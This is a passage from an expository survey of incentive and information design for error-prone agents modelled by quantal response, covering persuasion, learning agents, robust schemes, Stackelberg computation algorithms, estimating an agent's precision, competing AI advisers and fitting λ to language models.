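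The seller commits to recommending every good apple and slightly less than half of the bad ones. A recommended apple is then good with a probability just above 1/2, so the buyer follows her advice, and she makes a sale almost 2/3 of the time. The best information rule, like the best contract, leaves the agent nearly indifferent, so the buyer would never buy if he thought that only 32% of apples were good.

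Suppose the buyer may ignore any advantage smaller than 0.1. A recommended apple must then be good with probability 0.55, so the seller can recommend only 41% of the bad ones. Her sales fall from 67% to 61%.

This case is simple because there are only two kinds of apple and two actions. In general, persuasion is hard for the same reason a Stackelberg game is. The designer can't transfer any of her payoff to the agent, so the two payoffs from an action don't add up to a fixed surplus, and the actions can't be sorted in a single order.

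The designer may also need more messages than actions when the agent can make mistakes. For a perfect chooser, one message per action is always enough, because she can recommend what to do. Yang and Zhang give an example with two actions and three states of the world, one of them very unlikely. Designer and agent both earn 1 if one of the two likely states occurs and his action matches it, and nothing otherwise. With δ = 1, he chooses reliably only when he is certain of the state. With three messages, she can reveal the state exactly and earn almost 1. With two, she has to use the same message for the unlikely state and a likely one. The slight doubt this creates makes that message useless, so she earns at most about 1/2.

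δ is extreme in this example, since the agent may give up almost everything he could gain, but the underlying problem is general. The designer has to account for every action the agent might take after a message, not only his best one. With 10 actions, the designer may need up to 5,120 messages. Yang and Zhang give exact polynomial-time methods for problems where either the number of states or the number of actions is small. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard and, as in Stackelberg games, give a quasi-polynomial approximation.

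Small mistakes can greatly reduce the designer's payoff here too, as an example in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows. The paper also identifies a natural condition under which she can secure almost her full payoff.

### Agents who learn from experience

In the models so far, the agent knows what the designer has committed to. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) instead studies an agent who learns from past rounds which action to take. His regret is how much more he could have earned by using the best fixed rule from the start. Many common learning algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero.

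If the designer does the same thing in every round, the agent's overall behaviour is equivalent to a random choice whose expected payoff is δ below that of his best action, where δ is his average regret. The designer can therefore plan for an approximate best response without knowing which algorithm the agent uses.

However, a limit on the average loss allows larger mistakes than a limit on each action does. An agent who may lose 0.01 on average can make a mistake that costs him 0.1 in 10% of rounds. Suppose the designer in the work-or-shirk example makes working better by g. The agent can then shirk in a fraction δ/g of rounds, and her worst-case profit is

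(0.8 − 0.4δ/g)(15 − 2.5g).

With δ = 0.1, the principal's best choice is g = 0.55, which requires a payment of 6.37. The agent may still shirk 18% of the time, and she then earns 9.9. If no single mistake could lose him 0.1, she would pay 5.25 and earn 11.8.

The same trade-off explains the main guarantee Lin and Chen prove, that the designer loses at most an amount proportional to √δ. They also show that in some problems she can't do better. For a standard learning algorithm, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the designer's loss shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many rounds.

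Whether the designer can gain by changing her strategy as the agent learns depends on the kind of regret he avoids. An agent has no swap regret if, for each action, he would not have gained by replacing it with some other action every time he took it. Lin and Chen prove that the designer can gain at most an amount proportional to δ from such an agent, provided that he has no private information. But some algorithms favour whichever action has done best on average so far. An agent who uses one may have no regret about any fixed rule and still respond badly when the designer changes her behaviour. In one persuasion problem, she can earn significantly more from him than from a perfect chooser.

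### How does this compare with quantal response?

To use the logit formula, a designer has to know λ and assume that the agent's choices follow the logit curve. The worst-case approach requires knowing only δ, whatever causes the agent's errors.

A logit agent also fits the version of the approach that limits the average loss. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and |A| actions, Lin and Chen prove that he loses at most (1 + log(|A|λ))/λ on average. This bound is loose. With two actions and λ = 100, it is 0.063, but direct calculation shows that the largest possible average loss is 0.278/λ, or 0.0028.

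With this sharper figure, we can calculate what the designer gives up in the work-or-shirk example if she knows the agent's largest average loss but not the logit formula.

| Precision λ | Agent's largest average loss | Profit she can guarantee from the loss alone | Best profit if she knows the formula and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.014 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
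| 1 | 0.28 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 8.0 | 10.2 |

When λ is 2 or more, the formula is worth at most 0.3 to the principal. When λ is 0.5, her best policy is to pay nothing either way, but the worst case leaves out the unpaid work the agent does by mistake.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic because it assumes that the agent's errors depend on the designer's payoffs, which he may not know or care about. Suppose 20 actions are equally good for him and one of them is a disaster for her. A logit agent takes that action 5% of the time. A designer who plans for the worst case treats it as certain and may pay a great deal to prevent it. Planning this way makes more sense if the agent is hostile, or if she has no idea what causes his mistakes.

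When δ limits each action separately, the approach can also be too optimistic, because it ignores large errors, even very harmful ones. Suppose the worker, at a payment of 6.25, could also sabotage the project, which would leave him 2 worse off than working and cost the designer 1,000. With δ = 0.5, she ignores this possibility and expects to earn at least 11. A logit agent with λ = 2 would sabotage the project 1.3% of the time, at an average cost to her of 13, which is more than her expected profit. Limiting his average loss to 0.5 is instead too pessimistic, because it allows him to sabotage the project a quarter of the time.

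## Can one design serve agents whose rationality is unknown?

A designer may be fairly confident that an agent follows the logit formula but not know his precision λ. She may see only a few choices from each agent, or have to use one design for many agents whose λ differs. Researchers have studied this problem most fully for Bayesian persuasion, where the designer chooses what information to release instead of what to pay. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) study how well a single information rule can do when λ is unknown.

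In the model, the designer first commits to a rule, called a scheme, that determines which message she sends in each state of the world. She then learns the state, for example the quality of a product, and sends the message. The agent updates his beliefs correctly and chooses between two actions by the logit formula, so his mistakes come from choosing badly, not from misunderstanding the message.

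### A seller and an error-prone buyer

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3. The agent gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, and the designer earns 1 from any sale. If the agent chooses perfectly, the best scheme works as it did for the apples in the previous section. The designer recommends all the good products and enough bad ones, with a total probability of 0.3, to leave the agent indifferent between buying and not buying a recommended product. She reveals the rest as bad and sells with probability 0.6.

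A logit buyer follows such a recommendation only half the time, whatever his precision. At λ = 5 he also buys 0.7% of the products he knows to be bad, so the designer sells with probability 0.303, the same as if she told him the truth about every product. Because his errors are symmetric, the sales she gains by recommending bad products are offset by those she loses from making him less sure of the good ones.

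She can do better by recommending fewer bad products. If those she recommends have a total probability of b, buying a recommended product is worth d = (0.3 − b)/(0.3 + b) to the agent on average, and she sells with probability

(0.3 + b) / (1 + exp(−λd)) + (0.7 − b) / (1 + exp(λ)).

At λ = 5, this is highest when b is about 0.144. A recommended product is then good 68% of the time, the buyer accepts 85% of recommendations, and sales rise to 0.382.

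| Precision λ | Best b | Sales with the best b | Sales with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.410 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.364 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.382 | 0.303 |
| 20 | 0.220 | 0.497 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.273 | 0.568 | 0.300 |
| Infinite | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Sales are high at λ = 1 because a very noisy buyer often buys by accident. At that level of noise, the scheme designed for a perfect chooser does almost as well as the best scheme. It falls furthest short of the best scheme with buyers who are nearly perfect, because they too accept only half of the recommendations that leave them indifferent.

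### Why a cutoff is still the best scheme

Real products come in more than two grades. In a censorship scheme, the designer gives every product above some cutoff the same message, such as a quality badge, and reveals the exact grade of every product below it. She may have to randomise for products exactly at the cutoff. Feng and colleagues prove that for every λ, some censorship scheme is the best possible, provided the designer earns the same from every sale.

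The reason is the shape of the logit curve. As the buyer's expected gain from buying rises, his chance of buying climbs at an increasing rate until he is indifferent, and then at a decreasing rate. Suppose λ = 5 and two equally common products would lose him 1 and 0.2 if he bought them. If he can tell them apart, he buys 0.7% of the first and 26.9% of the second, or 13.8% on average. If he can't, he expects to lose 0.6 and buys only 4.7%. The designer therefore gains by revealing the grades of products he ought to reject. She gains by pooling products he ought to buy, because he buys 95.3% of products worth 0.2 and 1 when he can't distinguish them, and 86.2% when he can.

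The proof must establish how many bad products to add to the pool of good ones. It uses a straight line that touches the upper part of the logit curve at one point and crosses the lower part at another. This line and the piece of the curve to the left of the crossing form a roof that never dips below the curve and never bends downwards. Any message describes an average of products, and the roof's height at that average is at most the average of its heights at the individual products. No scheme can therefore sell more than the roof's average height over all products.

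A censorship scheme reaches this limit if the pooled message is where the line touches the curve and the cutoff is where the line crosses the curve. In the example at λ = 5, the line starts at a gain of −1, where the buyer's chance of buying is 0.007, and touches the curve at a gain of 0.352. Its slope is 0.626. The average product is worth −0.4 to the buyer, which is 0.6 above the starting point, so the limit is 0.007 + 0.626 × 0.6 = 0.382, as in the table.

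The same picture shows why the designer reveals less to more precise buyers. At a higher λ the curve is steeper near indifference, so the buyer accepts reliably at a smaller expected gain. The touching point therefore moves towards zero, and the designer can include more bad products in the pool.

The argument for a cutoff works for any response curve with the same S shape as the logit, including the one produced by normally distributed shocks. It also applies to a crowd of people who choose perfectly but have different tastes and all see the same message, because the share who buy follows the same kind of curve.

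A seller facing a perfect chooser needs only two messages, "buy" and "don't buy", but using only two can lose most sales when the buyer is noisy. In a three-product example by Feng and colleagues, a rare product gives the buyer 0.01, while two common and equally likely ones lose him 0.01 and 3. If the rare product has probability 0.001 and λ = 10, revealing which product is on offer sells 24% of the time, mostly because he buys the product that loses him 0.01 almost half the time it comes up. The two-message scheme designed for a perfect chooser groups nearly all of those products with the ones that lose him 3, and sells about 0.1% of the time. The ratio between these two sales rates grows without bound as the rare product becomes rarer and λ increases.

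### The factor-of-two guarantee

If the designer doesn't know λ, she can use the censorship scheme for a perfect chooser. Feng and colleagues prove that this always earns her at least half of what she could earn if she knew λ.

The proof compares the two schemes product by product. The scheme for a perfect chooser pools at least as many products as the best scheme for the true λ. After its pooled message, the buyer is indifferent or prefers to buy, so he buys with probability at least 1/2. If both schemes pool a product, the designer gets at least half as much from it as she would under the best scheme, which sells it with probability at most 1. If only the scheme for a perfect chooser pools it, the best scheme reveals it as a bad product, which the buyer would take at most half the time, so the designer loses nothing. If both schemes reveal it, they sell it equally often.

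The factor of 2 can't be improved for this scheme. In the example, the scheme earns 53% of the best possible payoff at λ = 100, and the share falls towards 50% as λ grows. At infinite λ the share jumps to 100%, because the buyer is then assumed to break the tie in the designer's favour.

### A better compromise

Feng, Ho and Tang left open whether another scheme could beat the factor of 2. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can. The designer can secure at least 89.96% of the payoff she could get if she knew λ by lowering the number of pooled products to the right level. The paper also proves that no scheme can guarantee a higher percentage in every problem.

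The seller can set b = 0.24 and get at least about 90% of the sales she could make if she knew the buyer's λ. A recommended product is then good 56% of the time instead of 50%. At λ = 5 she sells 0.346, compared with 0.303 under the scheme designed for a perfect chooser. If the buyer is perfect, she sells 0.54 instead of 0.6. Her percentage is lowest with perfect buyers, for whom the scheme recommends too few bad products, and with buyers whose λ is about 6.5, for whom it recommends too many.

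The best single cutoff does as well against the worst λ as choosing among several at random, even though different buyers call for different cutoffs. To show this, Feng and colleagues (2026) imagine an opponent who picks λ, possibly at random, to hurt the designer. Every logit curve switches from convex to concave at the point of indifference, so any average of them is still S-shaped and a cutoff is still the designer's best reply. As she pools more products, her payoff against such an average rises and then falls. These two facts let Feng and colleagues apply a standard minimax theorem, which gives one cutoff that is best against the worst λ.

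A cutoff is also best if the designer wants to maximise her worst-case payoff instead of her worst-case share, or to minimise the most she could lose by not knowing λ. The three goals may require different cutoffs, but for each she can choose one that reveals at least as much as the scheme for a perfect chooser.

If she uses the compromise, learning each buyer's λ exactly and tailoring the message to him would add at most 10.04% of the payoff she could get with that knowledge. But this guarantee assumes that she knows the buyer's payoffs and how common each product is, and that he follows the logit formula.

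Buyers also gain from the compromise. At λ = 5, the buyer's average payoff in the example is −0.003 under the scheme for a perfect chooser, 0.035 when b = 0.24 and 0.130 when b = 0.144. Feng and colleagues prove that a suitably chosen robust cutoff leaves the buyer at least as well off as the scheme for a perfect chooser does, whatever his λ.

However, more information can leave an agent who errs worse off. Suppose λ = 1 and there are two equally common products, one that would lose him 2 if he bought it and one that would lose him 8. If he can tell them apart, he buys the first 12% of the time it is offered and loses 0.12 on average across both products. If he can't, he expects to lose 5 from buying either, so he almost never buys and loses only 0.03 on average.

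### When the designer cares what she sells

A cutoff may no longer be best, even if the designer knows λ, when the designer's payoff depends on the state as well as the agent's action. For example, a video platform may earn more when a user watches a sponsored video than when he watches another one. Feng and colleagues show that the best censorship scheme may then earn only a fraction of the optimum, with the fraction shrinking in proportion to the number of states.

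If the agent's rationality, λ, is unknown, the designer may have no useful guarantee. In a two-state example from the paper, the agent loses 1 by buying a mild product and 2 by buying a costly one. The two products are equally common, and the designer earns 1 only when the agent buys the costly one. An agent who chooses perfectly never buys, but a noisy one sometimes does, and is more likely to if he thinks the product is mild. The designer therefore hides some of the costly products among the mild ones.

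If she hides a fraction p of them among all the mild ones, the buyer expects a loss of 1 + p/(1 + p). When λ is large, the hidden products earn her roughly

½ × p × exp(−λ(1 + p/(1 + p))).

Hiding more products gives the seller more chances of a sale but makes the buyer more suspicious of all of them. The best p is close to 1/λ, about 0.127 at λ = 10 and 0.001 at λ = 1,000. If she chooses p for a buyer with λ = 1,000 and meets one with λ = 10, she earns about a fortieth of what she could have. If she makes the opposite mistake, she earns almost none of what she could have.

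She could divide the mild products among several messages, each with a disguise suited to a different λ. But with L messages, each can use only about 1/L of the mild products, and only one or two of the disguises will suit the buyer she meets. Feng and colleagues prove this limit by considering the precisions L, L², and so on up to Lᴸ. For large L, every scheme earns at most 5/L of the best possible payoff at one or more of these precisions. Since L can be arbitrarily large, no scheme guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even if the designer knows that λ is above some minimum.

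The factor-of-two proof relied on a message that persuades the buyer half the time whatever his precision. No message can do that here, because even the mild product is a bad buy. His chance of buying therefore falls exponentially as λ rises. The designer's earnings from each product also matter. If she earned the same from both, revealing everything would be best at every λ.

The impossibility result concerns ratios, and the payoffs in this example are tiny. At λ = 10, even the best scheme sells a costly product to only about one buyer in a million. A designer who cares about the amount she loses rather than the fraction therefore has little reason to worry about choosing the wrong disguise.

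### What a rough estimate restores

Suppose the designer knows that λ lies between some λ₀ and Kλ₀. Feng and colleagues prove that, with only two states and a large enough λ₀, some scheme earns at least 1/(4√(eK) + 1)² of the best payoff. Their scheme randomises between revealing everything and using a disguise suited to the highest λ in the range. A buyer with a lower λ is less put off by that disguise, so the main drawback of using it on him is that it hides too few products, by a factor of at most about K. A disguise suited to the lowest λ would be riskier, because the buyer's chance of buying falls exponentially if the designer hides too many.

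The bound guarantees less than 1% of the best payoff when K = 2, and less than 2% even when K = 1 and the designer knows λ exactly. A simple disguise does much better in the example. If λ is between 10 and 20, hiding 8% of the costly products earns at least 92% of the best payoff. If λ is between 10 and 100, hiding 2.75% earns about half. A rough estimate of λ can therefore raise the payoff a great deal here, though a designer who earns the same from every sale doesn't need one. The next section explains how to get such an estimate from data.

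### Several advisers competing for one user

A user who takes advice from several AI systems faces several designers at once. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that each commit to a rule for how their AI adviser will converse. The user talks to all the advisers and then chooses an action. Each company has its own preferences about that action, and none needs to share the user's goals.

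The paper assumes instead that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs is within ε of the user's payoff, up to a constant. For example, a doctor's advisers may all want good treatment but each prefer a different manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has an adviser who favors it, these preferences can cancel out in the average, leaving only the wish for good treatment.

In a Nash equilibrium between the companies, none would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. If switching leads to the same outcome whichever company does it, the payoffs from switching can be averaged with the same weights. On that weighted average, the companies gain nothing from the switch, so the user would gain at most 2ε and is already doing almost as well as he would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

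For a user who best-responds, Collina and colleagues can guarantee identical outcomes if the aligned rule lets him learn his best action exactly. The argument doesn't work if he learns it only approximately. Suppose he values two drugs at 0.500 and 0.501 if one company switches, and at 0.501 and 0.500 if another does. The difference hardly matters to him, but he chooses a different drug, and a manufacturer gains or loses the whole sale.

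If he quantal-responds, his behaviour can't jump like this. At λ = 18 he chooses the first drug 49.6% of the time in one case and 50.4% in the other. Collina and colleagues prove that if two sets of estimates differ by at most x for every action, the probability of each action changes by at most a factor of exp(2λx). The outcomes of different companies' switches are then close enough that the averaging argument works with a small error.

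If his estimates after such a switch are always within η of the truth, his payoff in equilibrium falls short of his payoff with full information by at most

2ε + 2η + (exp(4λη) − 1) + log|A|/λ,

where |A| is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The last term is the cost of his own mistakes, which shrinks as λ rises. The term in brackets is the cost of the remaining differences between switches, and it grows with λ. With four actions and η = 0.001, the bound is best when λ is about 18, where it allows a loss of about 0.15 in addition to 2ε. With η = 0.01, the loss it allows is more than half of the payoff scale.

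As λ goes to infinity, the bound becomes useless, although a perfect chooser might still do well. The user can also choose his own λ by committing in advance to respond smoothly, which gives the companies more reason to inform him. But once he has heard their advice, he would do better to take the best action, so he needs a way to enforce that commitment.

In each round, he must also truthfully report his current estimate of every action's payoff. To show that such conversations make η small, the paper assumes that what he knows and what the advisers know are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Even then, with four actions and a 1% chance of failure, its formula requires about 10²⁷ rounds to guarantee η = 0.001. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

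The user can avoid relying on smooth response by testing all the advisers and then using only the one that gives him the highest average payoff. If he was doing much worse than the aligned rule allows, any company that switched to that rule would then win his business, and the outcome would be the same whichever company switched. He can best-respond in the usual way and still come within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could give him.

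Whether the companies' goals average out to the user's is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues created 100 simulated advisers by rewording a language model's prompt, and compared their film scores with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the advisers' scores had a mean squared error 71% lower than the best single adviser's, but the unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. These errors are averages, whereas the theorem requires a small error for every action in every state.

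## How can a designer compute the best incentive and learn the agent's noise?

A designer who knows λ still has to find the incentive that earns her the most. If she is setting a single payment, she can try every value on a fine grid, but a design with many parts has too many versions to try. For example, a patrol plan that covers each of 100 targets with some probability, in steps of 10%, has 11¹⁰⁰ versions, including any her guards could not carry out.

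### Why an uphill search can fail

Under the logit formula, the agent's choice probabilities change continuously with his payoffs, so the designer's expected payoff has no sudden jumps, but it can have several peaks. In the work-or-shirk example with λ = 5, she earns 8.0 if she pays nothing and less if she pays a little. A program that starts at zero and takes only small steps that raise her payoff would stay there and miss the payment of about 6.3, which earns her 10.6.

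Researchers call the best commitment against a quantal-responding agent a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. Only the agent makes errors, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) every player does. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, justify this assumption for guard patrols by noting that the defender plans with software while the attacker is a person. An earlier algorithm for these games used hill-climbing from many starting points, which did not guarantee finding the best commitment.

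Yang and colleagues use the fact that the designer's payoff is a fraction, N(x)/D(x), where x is the design. D adds up exp(λ × payoff) over the agent's actions, and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by what that action earns the designer. Since D is always positive, some design earns at least r exactly when

N(x) − r × D(x) ≥ 0 for some x.

The computer can therefore find the most the designer can earn by testing one amount at a time, halving the range of possible answers with each test. In the work-or-shirk example, the designer can earn 8 by paying nothing and can never earn more than 16, so the computer first tests 12. She can't earn that much, so it tests 10, which she can earn. The next two tests show that 11 is too much and 10.5 is possible. Ten tests narrow the range from a width of 8 to less than 0.01.

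Each question requires finding the highest value of N − rD, which can also have several peaks. At r = 10, an uphill search from a payment of zero would give the wrong answer, no. In a security game, a change of variables solves this problem. The attacker's payoff from target i falls linearly as its coverage xᵢ rises, so the target's weight in the logit formula is a constant times exp(−βᵢxᵢ), where βᵢ is λ times what the attacker loses if a guard is there. Searching over yᵢ = exp(−βᵢxᵢ) instead of xᵢ leaves only one peak. The resulting algorithm, GOSAQ, gets within any chosen ε of the best payoff in polynomial time.

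That guarantee no longer holds when the guards can't be assigned freely. An air marshal can't fly from A to B and then from C to D, so the coverage probabilities have to be averages of physically possible schedules. The equations for this constraint are linear in x but nonlinear in y, so the extra peaks may return.

For such cases, Yang and colleagues offer a second algorithm, PASAQ, which keeps x and replaces each curve with short straight segments. Each question then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, like the one used earlier to find the design with the largest margin. With enough segments, the designer can get as close to the best answer as she likes. Doubling the number of segments cuts the largest gap between a curve and its segments to about a quarter, but adds whole-number variables. She needs more segments for a more precise attacker, because his curves are steeper. The US Coast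 Guard used PASAQ to plan patrols in the port of Boston.

### The Dinkelbach method

In general games, the agent's payoff from each action can depend on all of the designer's probabilities, so the curves no longer separate by target. Černý's doctoral thesis, *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions*, which draws on work with Lisý, Bošanský and An, uses a Dinkelbach-type method for these games.

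Dinkelbach's method starts from any design and calculates its payoff r. It then finds the design with the highest N − rD, uses that design's payoff as the new r, and repeats. The payoff never falls, and when the highest N − rD is zero, no design has a payoff above r. In the work-or-shirk example with λ = 5, a designer who starts with a payment of 7.5 earns 9.97. The next four payments are 7.04, 6.64, 6.37 and 6.26, which earn 10.28, 10.50, 10.57 and 10.58.

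The method must still maximize N − rD at each step, and in general games the computer has to approximate this maximum. Černý claims that his algorithms are guaranteed to converge with bounded error, and reports that they run several orders of magnitude faster than leading general-purpose solvers. Games with several moves are harder to solve. Finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium in them is NP-hard even when they are zero-sum.

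### How noise ensures that a best design exists

Noise makes the best design harder to compute, but it also guarantees that one exists, even where pessimistic tie-breaking left the employer without a best payment. With noise, her expected payoff is continuous, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. At λ = 1,000, her best payment is 5.02, which earns her 11.98.

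*Stackelberg Stopping Games* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) studies a problem where this matters more. A sponsor announces a possibly random date when she will stop funding a project, and a developer then decides when to withdraw. In an example with three dates, the developer quits immediately if the sponsor plans to stop at the middle date, so she promises to continue to the end. But once the middle date arrives, she would rather stop.

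If she can't commit in advance, she needs a plan that she will have no reason to change later. Zhang and Zhou show that such a plan may not exist even if she can randomise, because the developer either stays or leaves at each date, and a tiny change in her plan can switch his choice. They then add an entropy term to the developer's payoff. This makes his response a smooth logit curve, and they prove that a stable plan then always exists. When the entropy term is small enough, that plan is also nearly stable in the original game, where the developer doesn't err. A designer can therefore use logit noise as a mathematical tool even when she doesn't believe her agent is noisy.

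### What choices reveal about payoffs

To use any of these methods, the designer needs to know how the agent will respond. If he follows the logit formula, the ratio of two choice probabilities is exp(λu₁)/exp(λu₂), because the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives

ln(P₁/P₂) = λ(u₁ − u₂).

The left side is called the log-odds. If a worker works 73% of the time, his log-odds are 1, so λ times the advantage of working is 1. A perfect chooser would have revealed only that working was better. But the designer still can't tell from this worker's choices whether λ is 1 and the advantage is 1, or λ is 0.5 and the advantage is 2.

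The designer can separate the agent's noise from his cost of working by changing a payment by a known amount. In the work-or-shirk example, effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the log-odds of working are λ(0.4t − c), where t is the payment for success and c is the cost of working. Each extra unit of pay adds 0.4λ to the log-odds. If the agent works 50% of the time at a payment of 5 and 73% of the time at 7.5, the log-odds have risen by about 1 over 2.5 units of pay, so λ is about 1. He is indifferent at 5, so his cost is 0.4 × 5 = 2.

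With real data these estimates are uncertain, and how uncertain depends heavily on the choice of payments. The table is for 100 observations at each payment and an agent whose true λ is 1.

| Payments tried | Standard error of the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 5 and 7.5 | 0.30 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.18 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 15 | 0.14 |

A wider spread between payments makes the effect of pay easier to see. But if the spread is too wide, the agent almost always makes the same choice, and the designer learns less from his choices. With payments of 5 and 7.5, she can't reliably tell whether λ is above 0.97, the level below which she should stop paying.

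The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how much effort helps. If he believes that it raises the chance of success by only 0.3, his log-odds will rise by 0.3 per unit of pay, and the designer will wrongly conclude that λ is 0.75 and that working costs him 2.67. She will still predict his response to every other payment on success correctly, because her two mistakes cancel out. But if she tells him the true odds, she won't expect his behavior to change, because she assumes he already knows them.

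The same reasoning applies to an agent who picks from a continuous range, such as a level of effort, as in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025). The density of his choices is proportional to exp(−λ × cost). If his cost is k(e − a)², where e is his effort and a is his favourite effort, his choices follow a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1/(2λk). The designer can therefore estimate a from the average of his choices, but can estimate only the product λk from their spread, not λ and k separately.

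### Learning about actions that a perfect agent never takes

If the only unknown is the payment at which a perfect chooser starts working, the designer can find it easily by raising the offer when he shirks and lowering it when he works. Eleven trials are enough to narrow a range of 20 to 0.01. When there are many actions, a noisy agent is more informative than a perfect one, because he sometimes takes actions that are never best.

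Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which this information is valuable.

| Designer's action | Designer's payoff if the agent picks A | Designer's payoff if he picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −99 | 1.1 |

The agent always gets 0.9 from A and 1 from B. A perfect chooser never picks A, so the designer takes action 2 and earns 1.1. A logit agent with λ = 7.6 picks A 32% of the time. With this agent, the designer earns about 32 on average from action 1 and loses about 31 from action 2, a risk she would never discover by watching perfect choosers.

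Their main result is that if a designer with m actions can see the agent's exact choice probabilities, m suitably varied strategies are enough for her to learn his payoff differences, however many actions he has. If he has n actions, she needs to find m(n − 1) differences, and each of her strategies gives her n − 1 independent log-odds. She can't learn the absolute level of his payoffs, but his behaviour doesn't depend on it.

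In practice she sees only individual choices. To estimate the payoffs to within ε with high probability, she then needs a number of observations proportional to

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²).

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ρ depends on the agent's precision and is typically about 1/n. Earlier methods for perfect choosers could need exponentially many observations in the worst case. But the advantage depends on the agent making enough mistakes. At λ = 100, he would pick A in the example only once in 22,000 choices.

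Wu, Fang and colleagues assume that the designer already knows λ, but for many purposes a wrong value does no harm. If she assumes that λ is 8 when it is really 4, she will estimate every payoff difference at half its true size, and her predictions will still be exactly right because they depend only on the product of λ and the payoff difference. She does need the true λ, however, if she wants to add something of known value to the agent's payoffs, such as money.

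### Learning while designing

Trying out incentives costs money, so a designer would rather earn rewards while she learns. *Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) studies this problem in a game of H steps that the designer and agent play T times. She announces a policy before each round, then sees the states, both sides' actions and her own rewards, but never the agent's rewards. The agent is a quantal responder whose precision she knows.

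The designer learns by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the description of the agent that makes his observed choices most probable. She also keeps every description that fits almost as well. Suppose λ = 1, she doesn't know the cost of working, and 73 of 100 agents have worked at a payment of 7.5. The best estimate of the cost is 2.0, but any cost from about 1.5 to 2.4 makes the data at most e² times less likely than the best estimate does.

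A designer who can keep experimenting picks the policy that would earn her the most under the most favourable description in this set. She earns a lot if that description is right, and otherwise the agent's choices help her rule it out. If she can use only old data, she should instead plan for the least favourable description.

The old data must cover several policies, much as the employer needs more than one payment to separate λ from the cost of working. Chen and colleagues show that data from a single policy are not always enough to determine how the agent would respond to another, even if the data cover every state and action.

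Their measure of success is regret, the total amount the designer loses over T rounds compared with using the best policy from the start. For an agent who considers only his immediate reward, and for rewards and transitions that depend linearly on d known features, they prove that regret is at most proportional to

dH²√(dT) + (1 + λB)dH²√T + exp(4λB)(1 + λB)³d²H² log T,

where B limits how much the agent's actions can differ in value to him. The average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. They prove a similar bound for more general reward functions.

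The last term grows slowly with T but can be very large from the start. The factor exp(4λB) is about 3,000 when λB = 2 and 485 million when λB = 5, so the bound may guarantee nothing useful for a very long time. It is a worst-case limit, and actual learning may be much faster. A version that is easier to compute uses the single best estimate plus an uncertainty bonus, and its bound also has the exponential factor in a √T term.

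An agent who plans ahead is harder to learn about. Adding the same amount to all his rewards in one state doesn't change what he does there, but it can change what he does earlier, because he may now want to reach that state. To identify his rewards, Chen and colleagues assume that the designer already knows something about them, such as their average over his actions.

### Is λ the same everywhere?

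If λ changes with the task or the stakes, an estimate from one contract may be wrong for another. Wu, Fang and colleagues cite experiments on people that put λ at 7.6, or between 4 and 16, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. A person with λ = 4 who chooses between two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1 picks the worse one 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a person with λ = 16.

Using λ = 7.6 for every rescaled game also assumes that higher stakes don't make people more careful, because doubling all the payoffs leaves the rescaled game unchanged. If λ is instead constant per dollar, higher stakes do make people more careful. A designer can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by offering the same contract at two scales.

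She should also try at least three payments, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of Basov's idea, that higher pay makes the agent more erratic and λ = 10/t. A designer who tries only payments of 5 and 7.5 will estimate λ at 1.33 and expect 99.5% of agents to work at a payment of 15, when only 93.5% will.

### Fitting λ to language models

Researchers have also fitted λ to language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct their earlier study of 1,855 games among seven models. In one game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have a number at least that high, and the opponent can challenge the claim. The fitted λ ranges from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

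Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared such values of λ with human ones in the earlier version, but they no longer do so and now treat λ only as a summary of fit. One reason is that its size depends on the unit of payoff. Another is that a language model's output already passes through a logit formula with an adjustable temperature. If a model scores each action in proportion to its payoff, halving the temperature doubles the fitted λ even though the model is unchanged.

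The fit also depends on the payoffs the researcher assumes the model is pursuing. The payoff formula used for the bluffing game rewarded players for the number they claimed, which the actual game didn't do. For each model, a fixed tendency to bluff predicted its new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model tested.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, about 90% of valid responses were cooperative. Yet the fitted λ was practically zero for every model with usable data, which would mean that the models chose at random. λ probably came out near zero because the assumed payoffs usually favoured betrayal, and no positive λ can describe an agent who mostly picks the action with the lower score.

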